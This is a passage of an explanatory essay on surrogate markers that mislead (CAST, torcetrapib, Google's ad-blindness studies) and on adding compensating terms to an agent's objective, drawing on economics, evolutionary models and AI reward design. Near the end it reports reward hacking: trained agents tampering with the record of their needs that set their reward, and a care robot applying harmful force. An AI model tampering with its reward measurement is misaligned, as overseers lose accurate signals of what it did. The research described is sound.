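Waiting for the final outcome is slow and expensive, so people often measure something that changes sooner. Doctors call this a surrogate endpoint, or surrogate marker. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for heart attacks. If an action's known effect on the outcome runs through the marker but a hidden effect bypasses it, a trial that measures only the marker can't detect the hidden effect.

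In the extreme case, a treatment harms health even though it improves a marker and a better marker improves health. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when the marker meets several earlier statistical criteria for a good surrogate.

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, studied when this can happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* gives three questions, drawn from his work, for judging the danger:

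1. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that doesn't pass through the marker?
2. Could the marker and the outcome be associated only because something else affects both?
3. Could the treatment change the marker in different people from those whose health depends on it?

The third possibility is that the averages mislead because they combine two kinds of patients. Suppose a drug affects health only through a marker, which it raises by 1 in 70% of patients and lowers by 1 in the other 30%. The marker makes no difference to the health of the first group, but each unit of it adds 10 to the health of the second. On average, the drug raises the marker by 0.4 and a higher marker improves health, yet the drug lowers average health by 3.

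Confounding can be just as misleading. Ambuehl and colleagues report a result about an analyst who assumes that salt affects blood pressure, that blood pressure affects how long people live, and that there are no other links. The analyst multiplies the correlations of the two links to infer the correlation between salt and length of life. The inferred correlation can be as high as 0.5 even when the true correlation is zero. It reaches 0.5 when each link has a correlation of about 0.71. With enough markers like blood pressure in the chain, it can come arbitrarily close to 1.

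The best-known failure of a marker involves heart rhythm. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which doctors took as a warning of sudden death. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected these drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with at least six extra beats an hour who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Before assigning each patient to a drug or a placebo, the investigators checked that one of the drugs suppressed that patient's extra beats, so by this marker the treatment worked in everyone who would receive it.

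After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on the drugs encainide and flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to NEJM Clinician. Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting or needing a pacemaker, were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would also have missed the danger. The investigators stopped both drugs without knowing how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

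CAST measured the total effect in one kind of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors were right to stop giving flecainide to patients like those in the trial, but that they often extended the finding to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Any estimate of k likewise applies only to the cases tested, since a different population may have a different hidden effect.

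A trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib had a similar outcome. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) gave 15,067 patients either atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin plus torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL, often called good cholesterol, had risen by 72.1%, and their LDL, the bad kind, had fallen by 24.9%. Both changes looked beneficial, but patients on torcetrapib had major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, at 1.25 times the rate of the others, and died at 1.58 times the rate.

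The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but ended the trial after a median of 550 days, NEJM Clinician reports. At the interim analysis, 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on atorvastatin alone, according to MDedge. With only a few hundred patients, the investigators would probably have seen a clear improvement in cholesterol but no sign of the extra deaths.

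Blood pressure was an obvious candidate for *M*, because torcetrapib also raised systolic pressure by 5.4 mm Hg. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose blood pressure rose less. This doesn't fully rule out blood pressure as a cause, since the size of the rise wasn't randomly assigned and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, and the investigators couldn't rule out harm from the mechanism that improved cholesterol. A designer measuring the suspected pathway might have measured blood pressure and missed most of the harm, which counting deaths captured regardless of the pathway.

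These two trials are famous because the marker failed so badly, and therefore they don't show how often markers mislead. The reporting standard *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* gives a more recent example, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Some hidden effects work by changing people's habits. If Google shows more ads on its search page, it gets more clicks that day. But if the ads are poor, users learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Here, *a* is the number of ads, *M* is users' willingness to click them, and *V* is what Google earns in the long run.

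Showing some users more ads for several months and comparing them with everyone else did not work as a way to measure what users learn from the extra ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) attributes this to the direct effect of the extra ads, which is much larger than the learned effect and varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Even a small variation could hide the learned effect.

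They solved this by showing both groups the same ads again after the test. Identical ads have no direct effect on the difference in clicks, so any remaining difference must come from what users learned earlier. The disadvantage is that this learned effect can't be measured until the test ends, which may take months.

To follow the change while it was happening, they also picked a new random set of users each day from those who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. They compared these users with those who had been seeing the new version all along. Both groups saw the same version that day and differed only in what they were used to.

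They tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Users' willingness to click rose or fell gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve and at a similar rate for all ten changes. The conference paper behind this work, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), found that the direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to.

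Then, in 2011, Google altered the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether users are satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They call the idea that more ads bring more money misguided in the long run, though short tests might have supported it.

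Google's method measures one pathway that the researchers already suspected, so it is more sensitive than the two-level test but can't detect pathways they hadn't thought of. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment that randomises users can't show how advertisers or publishers are affected, or how they react. For instance, if showing fewer ads led advertisers to bid more for each ad slot, the comparison would not show it.

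### Estimating long-term effects from short experiments

Each of Google's long studies usually took about three months, so the team had very few of them to learn from. It used them to build a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from measures available early on. Many companies now do something similar with a method called the surrogate index, developed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. It works as follows:

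1. In historical data, fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures.
2. Run a short experiment on the new action and collect the same measures.
3. Use the formula to predict the long-term outcome for each person in the experiment.
4. Compare the average prediction for those who got the action with the average for those who didn't.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's three assumptions. The experiment must assign the action fairly, and the relationship between the short-term measures and the long-term outcome must be the same in the historical data as in the experiment. The third assumption, called surrogacy, is that once we know people's short-term measures and background characteristics, knowing whether they got the action does not help us predict the outcome. The paper also offers a method for cases where an unmeasured factor affects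 both the short-term measures and the outcome.

Surrogacy is the difficult assumption here, because it requires every pathway from the action to the outcome to show up in the short-term measures. If a hidden effect has no early signs, the assumption fails and the index will miss the effect, however much data the designer has. Torcetrapib would have looked excellent on an index built only from cholesterol. It might have looked worse on an index that included aldosterone and blood pressure, but only if the historical data had shown how much those mattered.

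A short experiment can also miss later effects of an action that continues after the experiment ends. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that many experiments involve continued exposure, which can affect people after the short measurement period. For example, a user who keeps seeing too many ads may behave normally at the end of the first week but lose patience in the third month. This problem is common because most designers want to know the effect of a permanent change.

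In medicine, researchers may have an older study that measured both a marker and the patient outcome, and a new study that measured only the marker. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) proposes ways to gauge the risk that the new treatment improves the marker but harms the patient. These measures can show when a marker is too risky to rely on, but they can't replace the missing outcome data.

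The evidence from online platforms is more reassuring. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision about launching a change as two months of data 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to do better than the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the outcome they wanted to improve.

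However, two months may be too short to reveal a reversal. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality controls from the ranking of posts, including those that demoted clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

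Both cases involve content quality, one of three areas where the workshop's participants expected reversals. The other two were games that get more money from players but drive them away, and some pricing experiments. The Netflix figure offers little reassurance to a designer working in any of these areas.

An early measurement can also get the sign of an effect right but badly underestimate its size. When the music service Pandora randomly varied the number of ads it played, the effects after a year could be more than twice those after two months. When analysts estimated the long-term effects from ordinary records, without using the randomisation, their estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with sophisticated statistical methods.

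A surrogate can also stop working because people begin to aim at it. One participant described a team that learns that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty. The team could send everyone a notification on the seventh day, which would raise the short-term measure without making anyone more likely to stay. This is an example of Goodhart's law, so a surrogate validated on past experiments needs to be checked again once an agent has it as a target.

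Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. Even a few such experiments help, because they show whether short-term measures can be trusted for that type of action. But teams tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so the long-running ones provide much more evidence about actions that looked good early on than about those that looked bad. Some of the actions that looked bad may have had a delayed benefit, as YouTube's did. A designer can avoid this bias by following a random sample of actions for the full period, stopping early only if the results show serious harm.

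## How to change the objective to make up for what the agent does not know

A designer who has measured an effect the agent doesn't know about can change what the agent maximises without changing its beliefs. This can work even if the agent couldn't understand or wouldn't believe an explanation of the effect.

In the running example, with b = 10 and k = 3, the designer makes up for the hidden effect by adding a compensating term, −3a, to the agent's objective. The agent then maximises 10a − a²/2 − 3a and chooses 7, the informed best action. The agent still has no *M* in its diagram and doesn't need to know why the term is there. If the hidden effect is a benefit of 3 per unit, the designer adds 3a and the agent chooses 13.

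A flat charge per unit has to match the hidden harm of one more unit at the best action, which may differ from the harm at the agent's present action. In the earlier example, where the total hidden harm is a²/4, the agent chooses 10, and one more unit there does 5 of harm. A charge of 5 would lead the agent to choose 5, but the best action is about 6.7, which requires a charge of about 3.3. The gap between the right charge and the harm at the agent's present action is wider in the threshold example, where each unit above 8 does 20 of hidden harm. Charging 2 on every unit or 20 on only the units above 8 would lead the agent to the best action, 8.

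### Pigou's tax and what the agent already counts

Economists know this correction as a Pigouvian tax. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou observed that industrialists are generally interested only in the private net product of their operations, meaning what they gain. Where this differs from the social net product, which includes effects on everyone else, self-interest doesn't direct resources to their best use. New World Encyclopedia's *Arthur Cecil Pigou* describes the remedy as a mixture of taxes and subsidies that makes up the difference. A factory whose smoke does 3 of harm per unit of output would pay a tax of 3 per unit.

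The factory's owner may know all about the smoke and simply not bear its cost. In the terms used earlier, the agent chooses a = b − w·k̂, where k̂ is the harm it believes in and w is the weight it gives to that harm. A charge of c per unit lowers its choice to b − w·k̂ − c. The best action is b − k, so the right charge is

c = k − w·k̂.

The charge covers the part of the harm that the agent doesn't already count. With k = 3:

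| Agent | Believed harm, k̂ | Weight, w | Right charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Indifferent, like the factory owner | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Underrates the harm | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Knows the harm but gives it half weight | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Informed and fully concerned | 3 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that does not know about an indirect effect of its action needs the same penalty in its objective as an agent that knows about the effect but does not care about it. A designer can therefore correct the agent without knowing which kind it is. The difference matters only if the agent later learns about the effect.

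### A charge that works when only the agent sees b

Suppose again that b is 4 or 16 with equal probability, and that k = 0.8b. The agent sees b before it acts. The designer doesn't see b, but knows that the hidden harm is 0.8 times the benefit. The best action is b − 0.8b, or b/5, which is 0.8 when b is 4 and 3.2 when b is 16.

A flat charge cannot achieve this, because it lowers the agent's choice by the same amount in both situations. The choice needs to fall by 3.2 when b is 4 and by 12.8 when b is 16. The best flat charge is the average harm, 8, which makes the agent choose −4 when b is 4 and 8 when b is 16.

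Subtracting 2a² works in both situations. The agent then maximises b·a − a²/2 − 2a², and one more unit seems to gain b − 5a, which is zero at a = b/5. The designer can find this term without ever seeing b:

1. If the agent is acting correctly, it chooses a = b/5, so its action reveals that b = 5a.
2. The hidden harm per unit in that situation is 0.8 × 5a, or 4a.
3. The charge for one more unit at level a should therefore be 4a. Adding up these charges from 0 to a gives 2a².

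| Correction | Action when b is 4 | Action when b is 16 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | −40.8 |
| Subtract 8a | −4 | 8 | −8.8 |
| Order the agent to do 2 units | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 2a² | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.72 |

Here the flat charge does worse than a simple order because it lets the agent respond far too strongly to b. The rising charge still lets the agent use what it knows, but cuts its response to a fifth.

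The designer's estimate need not be exact. If the true slope is 0.7 instead of 0.8, subtracting 2a² gives a result that is on average 0.68 below the best possible, while leaving the agent uncorrected gives one about 33 below.

For k = m·b, the term to subtract is m·a²/(2(1 − m)), which grows without bound as m approaches 1. If m is above 1, the best action falls as b rises. No term that depends only on the action can produce that pattern, because an agent that sees a larger benefit will never choose a smaller action. The designer then has to set the action directly or base the term on something else.

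### Why people value food as well as descendants

A similar design problem arises in evolution. If only leaving descendants matters, it isn't obvious why people want food and sex for their own sake. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) attributes these desires to gaps in what people understand. It treats natural selection as if it chose people's preferences, since people whose preferences lead to more descendants come to dominate the population.

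They show that an agent with a perfect understanding of causes and probabilities should value only the final goal, because also valuing intermediate actions, such as eating, would distort its choices. An agent without that understanding does better if it values some intermediate actions too. It should value each action only for the part of its worth that it fails to grasp. For example, someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

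In the model, an agent decides once whether to accept an offer, such as food in a risky place. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which has probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent gets a noisy signal of each probability and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if one signal is much more reliable. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and accepting may carry a bonus or a penalty. The agent accepts if its estimate of *p* − *q*, plus any bonus or minus any penalty, is above zero.

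A small change in the bonus changes the agent's choice only when the agent was nearly indifferent, so only its errors in those cases matter when choosing the bonus. The best bonus makes the agent indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting are, on average, equally good.

The agent may need a bonus for accepting even if it usually overrates the offer. Suppose the true advantage of accepting averages 0.1 plus half the agent's estimate. If the estimate is typically 0.6, the true advantage is typically 0.4, so the agent usually overrates the offer. But when the estimate is −0.1, the true advantage averages 0.05, and the agent wrongly refuses. The true advantage averages zero when the estimate is −0.2, so the agent should get a bonus of 0.2 for accepting. Correcting the average error would wrongly discourage the agent from accepting.

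The less informative the agent's estimate is about the true advantage, the stronger the correction has to be. If the true advantage were 0.1 plus a tenth of the estimate, the best bonus would be 1, the same as the value of success. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. People have some control over it, but the urge to blink becomes overwhelming within seconds, and they rarely have good evidence that not blinking would be wise.

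A bonus may recover only part of the success rate that an agent loses through ignorance. In one of the paper's examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a bonus, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. The best bonus, 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%, while an agent that knew *q* would succeed 55.6% of the time.

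### Corrections that depend on the situation

An agent's errors about the same action may differ between settings. Samuelson and Swinkels compare eating a steak that is already there with hunting for one. They suppose that people can judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but are bad at judging the risk of a future famine. If so, the agent's own judgement should count for more when it decides whether to hunt than when it decides whether to eat the steak in front of it.

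In a numerical example, the best push towards accepting is 3/8 when the option is in plain view and 1/8 when it isn't. A single bonus can't provide both, but a bonus of 1/8 for accepting combined with a penalty of 1/4 for refusing an option in plain view can. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why cashews are hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. Their evidence consists mostly of everyday examples like this one, so they show how such preferences could be useful, not that they evolved for this reason. A designer can likewise compensate for an agent's error with a bonus or penalty tied to a visible feature that tends to accompany the error.

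The need for a correction also depends on whether the agent would discover its mistake in time. Suppose one trip in 1,000 through a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite and the rest are uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the others ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but most people who eat it learn to stop. Someone who crosses the swamp every day learns nothing until the fatal bite. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people fear snakes more than mushrooms, and why the fear persists when someone tells them a particular snake is harmless.

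### Combining what the designer knows with what the agent knows

Samuelson and Swinkels study an agent that misreads its evidence. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, study one that reads its evidence correctly but lacks the designer's evidence. The designer, whom they call the principal, observes a signal *s* about an unknown state of the world. The signal *s* stands for facts that stay constant over many generations, such as the value of fatty food. The agent observes a signal *t*, which stands for local facts, such as where the prey is today. The agent's action *x* and the state together determine its fitness *y*, measured in offspring.

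The designer wants the action that is best given both signals. Rayo and Robson consider four scenarios, depending on whether the agent knows *s* and whether the designer can make the agent's utility depend on *t*:

| | Utility can depend on *t* | Utility can't depend on *t* |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent knows *s*** | Reward fitness, or reward the right action directly | Reward fitness |
| **Agent doesn't know *s*** | Reward the right action directly | Reward fitness and add a compensating term |

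Rewarding the right action directly means giving the agent 1 if it does exactly what is best for that *t* and 0 otherwise. This makes the agent an automaton and requires a rule for every situation it might meet. Rayo and Robson consider the bottom right scenario the most realistic for humans, who aren't born knowing these long-run facts and constantly draw their own inferences.

Their main theorem covers that scenario. It says that the designer can always get the best action by giving the agent the utility

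U = y + α(x, s),

where α is a compensating term that depends only on the action and on the designer's signal. They construct α in the same way as the charge of 2a² above. For each action, find the *t* that would make it the right one. Work out how much an agent that knew only this *t* would expect to gain from slightly more of the action, and make α cancel that gain. The agent then stops at the right place.

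The theorem requires that returns diminish and that higher signals indicate higher states. It also requires that a higher state make every action more worthwhile, and that doing more of one action never make another less worthwhile. Under these conditions, the agent does as well as if it had both signals. If there are several actions, the designer adds together one term for each.

### A worked example

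Suppose fitness is y = −(x − σ)², so the agent should match its action to an unknown number σ. Both signals equal σ plus random error, with no other information about σ. The best estimate of σ is then λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the designer's share of the total precision. (The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error.) The utility that leads the agent to this estimate is

U = y − (λ/(1 − λ))(x − s)².

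The added term penalises the agent for moving away from *s*, and the penalty is heavier the more precise the designer's signal is.

Let s = 20, t = 10 and λ = 0.25, so the agent's signal is three times as precise as the designer's. The best action is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5. An agent that cared only about fitness would choose 10. With the added term, λ/(1 − λ) is 1/3, and the agent maximises

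−(x − 10)² − (x − 20)²/3,

apart from a constant. The slope is zero when (x − 10) + (x − 20)/3 = 0, which gives x = 12.5. If the agent's signal has an error variance of 4 and the designer's has 12, the expected squared error falls from 4 to 3.

Slides by Rayo and Robson from May 2012 apply the method to effort, with fitness equal to σx − C(x), where C is the cost of effort. If C(x) = x²/2, fitness has the same form as the direct effect in the running example, with σ in place of b. The best utility subtracts (λ/(1 − λ))(C(x) − s·x) from fitness. With the same numbers, the agent again chooses 12.5. An agent with this utility acts as if the cost of effort varied from task to task, even though the true cost is the same. Rayo and Robson find this plausible, since a 10 km walk seems less tiring with a magnificent view than on the way to work.

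A designer may know more than the agent about one matter and less about another. In Rayo and Robson's two-dimensional example, the agent chooses two actions, x₁ and x₂, to match two unrelated unknowns:

U = y − (λ₁/(1 − λ₁))(x₁ − s₁)² − (λ₂/(1 − λ₂))(x₂ − s₂)².

Suppose both of the designer's signals are 20 and both of the agent's are 10. If λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.9, the penalty weights are 1/9 and 9, and the agent chooses 11 for the first action and 19 for the second. A single weight for both actions would move the agent too far from its own signal on the first action, where it is well informed, or not far enough on the second, where it is not.

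Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger over a whole trip. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, so a strong inherited fear of bears does little harm. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker on the spot can best judge whether it is safe. But a single encounter with a bear is also more dangerous than a single river crossing, which might explain the difference in fear without any difference in information.

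### How far the model applies to a missing pathway

Rayo and Robson's model has signals about a state, not literal pathways. Their agent knows how its action and the state produce fitness, and its expectations given its signal are right on average, unlike those of an agent with no *M* in its diagram. In the abstract of the paper's 2014 revision, which comes closer to the problem here, Rayo and Robson argue that the strength of a preference for an outcome such as food depends on how ignorant the individual is of the outcome's significance, and not simply on how much the outcome contributes to fitness.

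The method for constructing the term doesn't require the agent to be right on average. For a single action, the proof assumes only two things about the agent's signal *t*: a higher *t* makes the agent want to do more, and it also raises the amount that is best to do. Both hold in the running example when k = 0.8b, with b as the agent's signal, so the method gave the right charge there.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, still explain utility as a way of passing on what generations of ancestors experienced. They add that an individual has too few offspring to learn from, which is another reason to value something other than offspring. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each once, then commits to whichever did better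 and breaks ties at random, will choose A only two-thirds of the time, whereas one who inherits a preference for A will always choose it. An AI agent has the same difficulty when its true outcome is rare or slow to appear, even if nothing is missing from its diagram.

### What happens when the agent learns about the harm

A compensating term is right only for a particular state of ignorance. Suppose the agent in the running example has a charge of 3 and then learns that k is 3. It subtracts the harm twice, once because of the charge and once because it knows k, so it maximises 10a − a²/2 − 3a − 3a and chooses 4.

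| | Action | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, no charge | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Ignorant, charge of 3 | 7 | 24.5 | 0 |
| Informed, charge of 3 | 4 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Informed, no charge | 7 | 24.5 | 0 |

Double counting causes as large a loss here as the original ignorance did. If the agent learns gradually, the loss grows gradually. For example, when the agent believes the harm is 1.5, it chooses 5.5 and the loss is about 1.1.

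The loss from double counting isn't always this large. When k = 0.8b and the designer subtracts 2a², an agent that learns about the harm chooses b/25 instead of b/5. It does very little, but the average loss is only 1.74, compared with 43.52 for an agent that doesn't know about the harm and has no correction. If a designer doesn't know whether the agent has learned about a severe harm, keeping the correction may be safer than removing it.

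A Pigouvian tax on an indifferent agent doesn't become outdated in this way, because a factory owner who learns more about the smoke still gives it no weight. A charge that suits both kinds of agent at first becomes wrong for the ignorant one once it is informed.

The agent may also learn from the charge. Someone who sees a new tax on a product may conclude that the product is harmful and avoid it for that reason as well. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that their agent doesn't draw such conclusions from its own urges. Suppose the agent in the worked example above inferred from its utility that the designer's signal was 20. Its own best estimate would rise to 12.5, and the penalty would then move it further, to about 14.4.

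A designer can avoid double counting by setting the total the agent counts for this harm, instead of adding to what it already counts. For example, the designer could instruct the agent to count the harm as 3 per unit, whatever its own estimate. An agent that doesn't know about the harm then adds 3, and one that already estimates it at 3 changes nothing. This works only if the agent can separate that harm from everything else in its forecast.

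The agent's choices can also show that it has learned about the harm. With a charge of c, an agent that fully cares about the outcome chooses b − k̂ − c. If b is 10 and the charge is 3, a fall in the action from 7 to 5 probably means that the agent has begun to believe in a harm of 2, and the designer should cut the charge to 1. Before cutting it, the designer has to check that b hasn't changed, because a fall in b would also lower the action.

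A more ambitious solution is to build an agent that treats its objective as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent interpret its reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce the side effects of badly specified rewards. In principle, such an agent could recognise that a penalty was included to cover a harm it has since learned about, and stop counting that harm twice.

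### Falling birth rates

A correction can also become outdated when the world changes. If someone finds a way to keep pests down without sparrows, the hidden harm of killing sparrows disappears. But an agent that still has a charge of 3 will keep choosing 7, even though the best action is now 10.

Rayo and Robson explain falling birth rates partly in this way. During the demographic transition, incomes rose but people had fewer children. If people cared only about offspring, we would expect them to spend some of the extra income on having more. Instead, people readily have fewer children in exchange for other things they value. When people were hunter-gatherers, valuing those things for their own sake led to choices that were good in evolutionary terms. Contraception is one of the changes that may have ended this, because a desire for sex used to lead to children whether or not anyone was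 thinking about having them, and now it often doesn't.

This is mainly a changed pathway rather than double counting. An example closer to double counting is people who learn about nutrition but still have the cravings that made up for their ancestors' ignorance of it.

The explanation is hard to test against its rivals because lower child mortality, the rising cost of education and better-paid work for women could also have reduced births, and they came with many of the same economic changes. Rayo and Robson also adjust their measure of offspring for quality, so parents who have fewer children but invest more in each may be giving up less fitness than the birth rate suggests.

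Schulz (2014) raises a more general objection. Biologists and economists both describe success as maximising a quantity, and some writers have treated fitness and utility as fundamentally the same quantity. Schulz argues that the step from one to the other is convincing only in a special set of cases. Rayo and Robson argue that fitness and utility differ, but they still assume that natural selection has produced close to the best possible utility function.

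Even if the explanation is right, people who have few children aren't necessarily making a mistake. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people may disagree with the outcome that natural selection favoured. The outdated correction is a problem for achieving that outcome, but evolution is the designer only in the model.

### Rewards for limited AI agents

AI researchers have found compensating terms by experiment. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) first described the method. The designer chooses a measure of success, called fitness, then runs the same kind of agent with many different rewards and keeps the one that leads to the highest fitness, called the optimal reward. The designer doesn't need to know what the agent is missing, as long as fitness includes the total effect of the agent's actions.

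In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird looking for worms. A worm sits at the end of one of three corridors, and after the bird eats it, another appears in a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it gets to the end of the right corridor. It plans as if only what it sees at each moment mattered, so it doesn't take into account that it has just found a corridor empty.

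Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms, because it got stuck waiting in places where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird hadn't done recently. A bird with that reward ate 408.7, although its model of where worms appear was just as bad.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. If it couldn't plan at all, no reward helped. If it could plan eight steps or more, it could find its way to any worm, and the designer's goal was the best reward. In between, the extra reward for novelty helped a lot, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. The best correction depends on the agent's limits, so a designer who upgrades the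 agent should look for the best correction again.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of an agent with a gap in its causal model. Part of the bird's world was a dark room where it couldn't tell two locations apart. A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering the room because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side, but it kept coming out on the side where it had entered. The best reward included a large penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong, so the bird took the longer route around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the bird rewarded only for eating and 0.0903 for the best bird that avoided the room.

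The same reward also worked in a world where a fan blew the bird backwards. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0335 when it was rewarded only for eating. A penalty for bad predictions can therefore make up for a gap in the agent's knowledge that the designer hasn't identified. But the penalty can't help an agent whose wrong model fits what it observes, like the one that attributed the missing 30 to bad conditions.

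### Why reward shaping can't make this correction

Designers often add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn faster. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a way to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and the agent receives the difference in potential whenever it moves from one state to another. The paper also proves that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, may change the best behaviour unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

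This guarantee makes the method unsuitable here, because a compensating term has to change what the agent considers best. Suppose the agent in the running example adds one unit at a time, and each unit lowers the potential by 3. It loses 3 per unit, just as with the compensating charge. But when the task ends, the potential returns to zero and the agent gets back everything it lost. Its total is the same as without the charge, so it still chooses 10. To change that choice, the charge must not be returned.

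Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each action is. Singh and colleagues note that the agent eventually replaces these estimates with what it learns, so the effect fades. In the worm experiment with hidden food, the bird had to keep exploring throughout its life, so a temporary effect wouldn't have been enough.

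An agent that plans only a few steps ahead is an exception. If the refund comes after those steps, the agent treats the charge as final and does less. That correction would disappear once the agent could plan far enough ahead to take the refund into account.

### Recent searches for better rewards

Language models now write many of the candidate rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes rewards as code, the system trains an agent on them, and the model revises the code based on the results. On one task, pressing a button with a robot arm, the best of eight candidate rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. The paper tested 30 ways to refine these methods, and only four clearly helped.

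The search can correct only for what the measure of success records. In a simulated care task, one robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In tests with humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained agents got at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The only two raters had helped write the paper, though they were highly confident in their ratings of the humanoid robots.

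If the designer has no good measure of success, a person or a model has to judge the results instead. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which is about agents for a racing game, assumes that the true measure of success isn't available during the search, since defining success can be as hard as designing the reward. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the Gran Turismo method has a vision-language model compare the trained agents, then collects human feedback on the agent the model selects.

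Judges have trouble with effects they can't see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 for care tasks, where success depends partly on contact force. The paper recommends giving automated judges measurements such as contact force as well as video. If nothing the judge sees reveals an effect, the reward that the search produces will not account for it either.

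An agent can also learn to increase an added reward by tampering with how it is measured. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied agents with three simulated needs, whose total reward in an episode could never exceed the relief of the needs they started with. Researchers have proposed such limits because they reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. In both tasks, agents still learned to tamper with the record of their needs that determined the reward. A designer who adds a penalty should therefore check that the agent can't alter the measurement it is based on, for example by under-reporting how much it has done.

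The correction can also be updated as the agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a method that recalculates the reward to suit the agent's current behaviour. In one example, the agent starts by choosing actions at random. The first reward penalises only the worst action, and the agent stops taking it. The next reward penalises the two worst, and so on. A fixed charge, by contrast, suits the agent only until it learns something new. But to recalculate the reward, the designer must know which actions are bad, and if an effect is hidden, the designer must measure the final outcome again as conditions change.

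## Whether to tell the agent about the pathway

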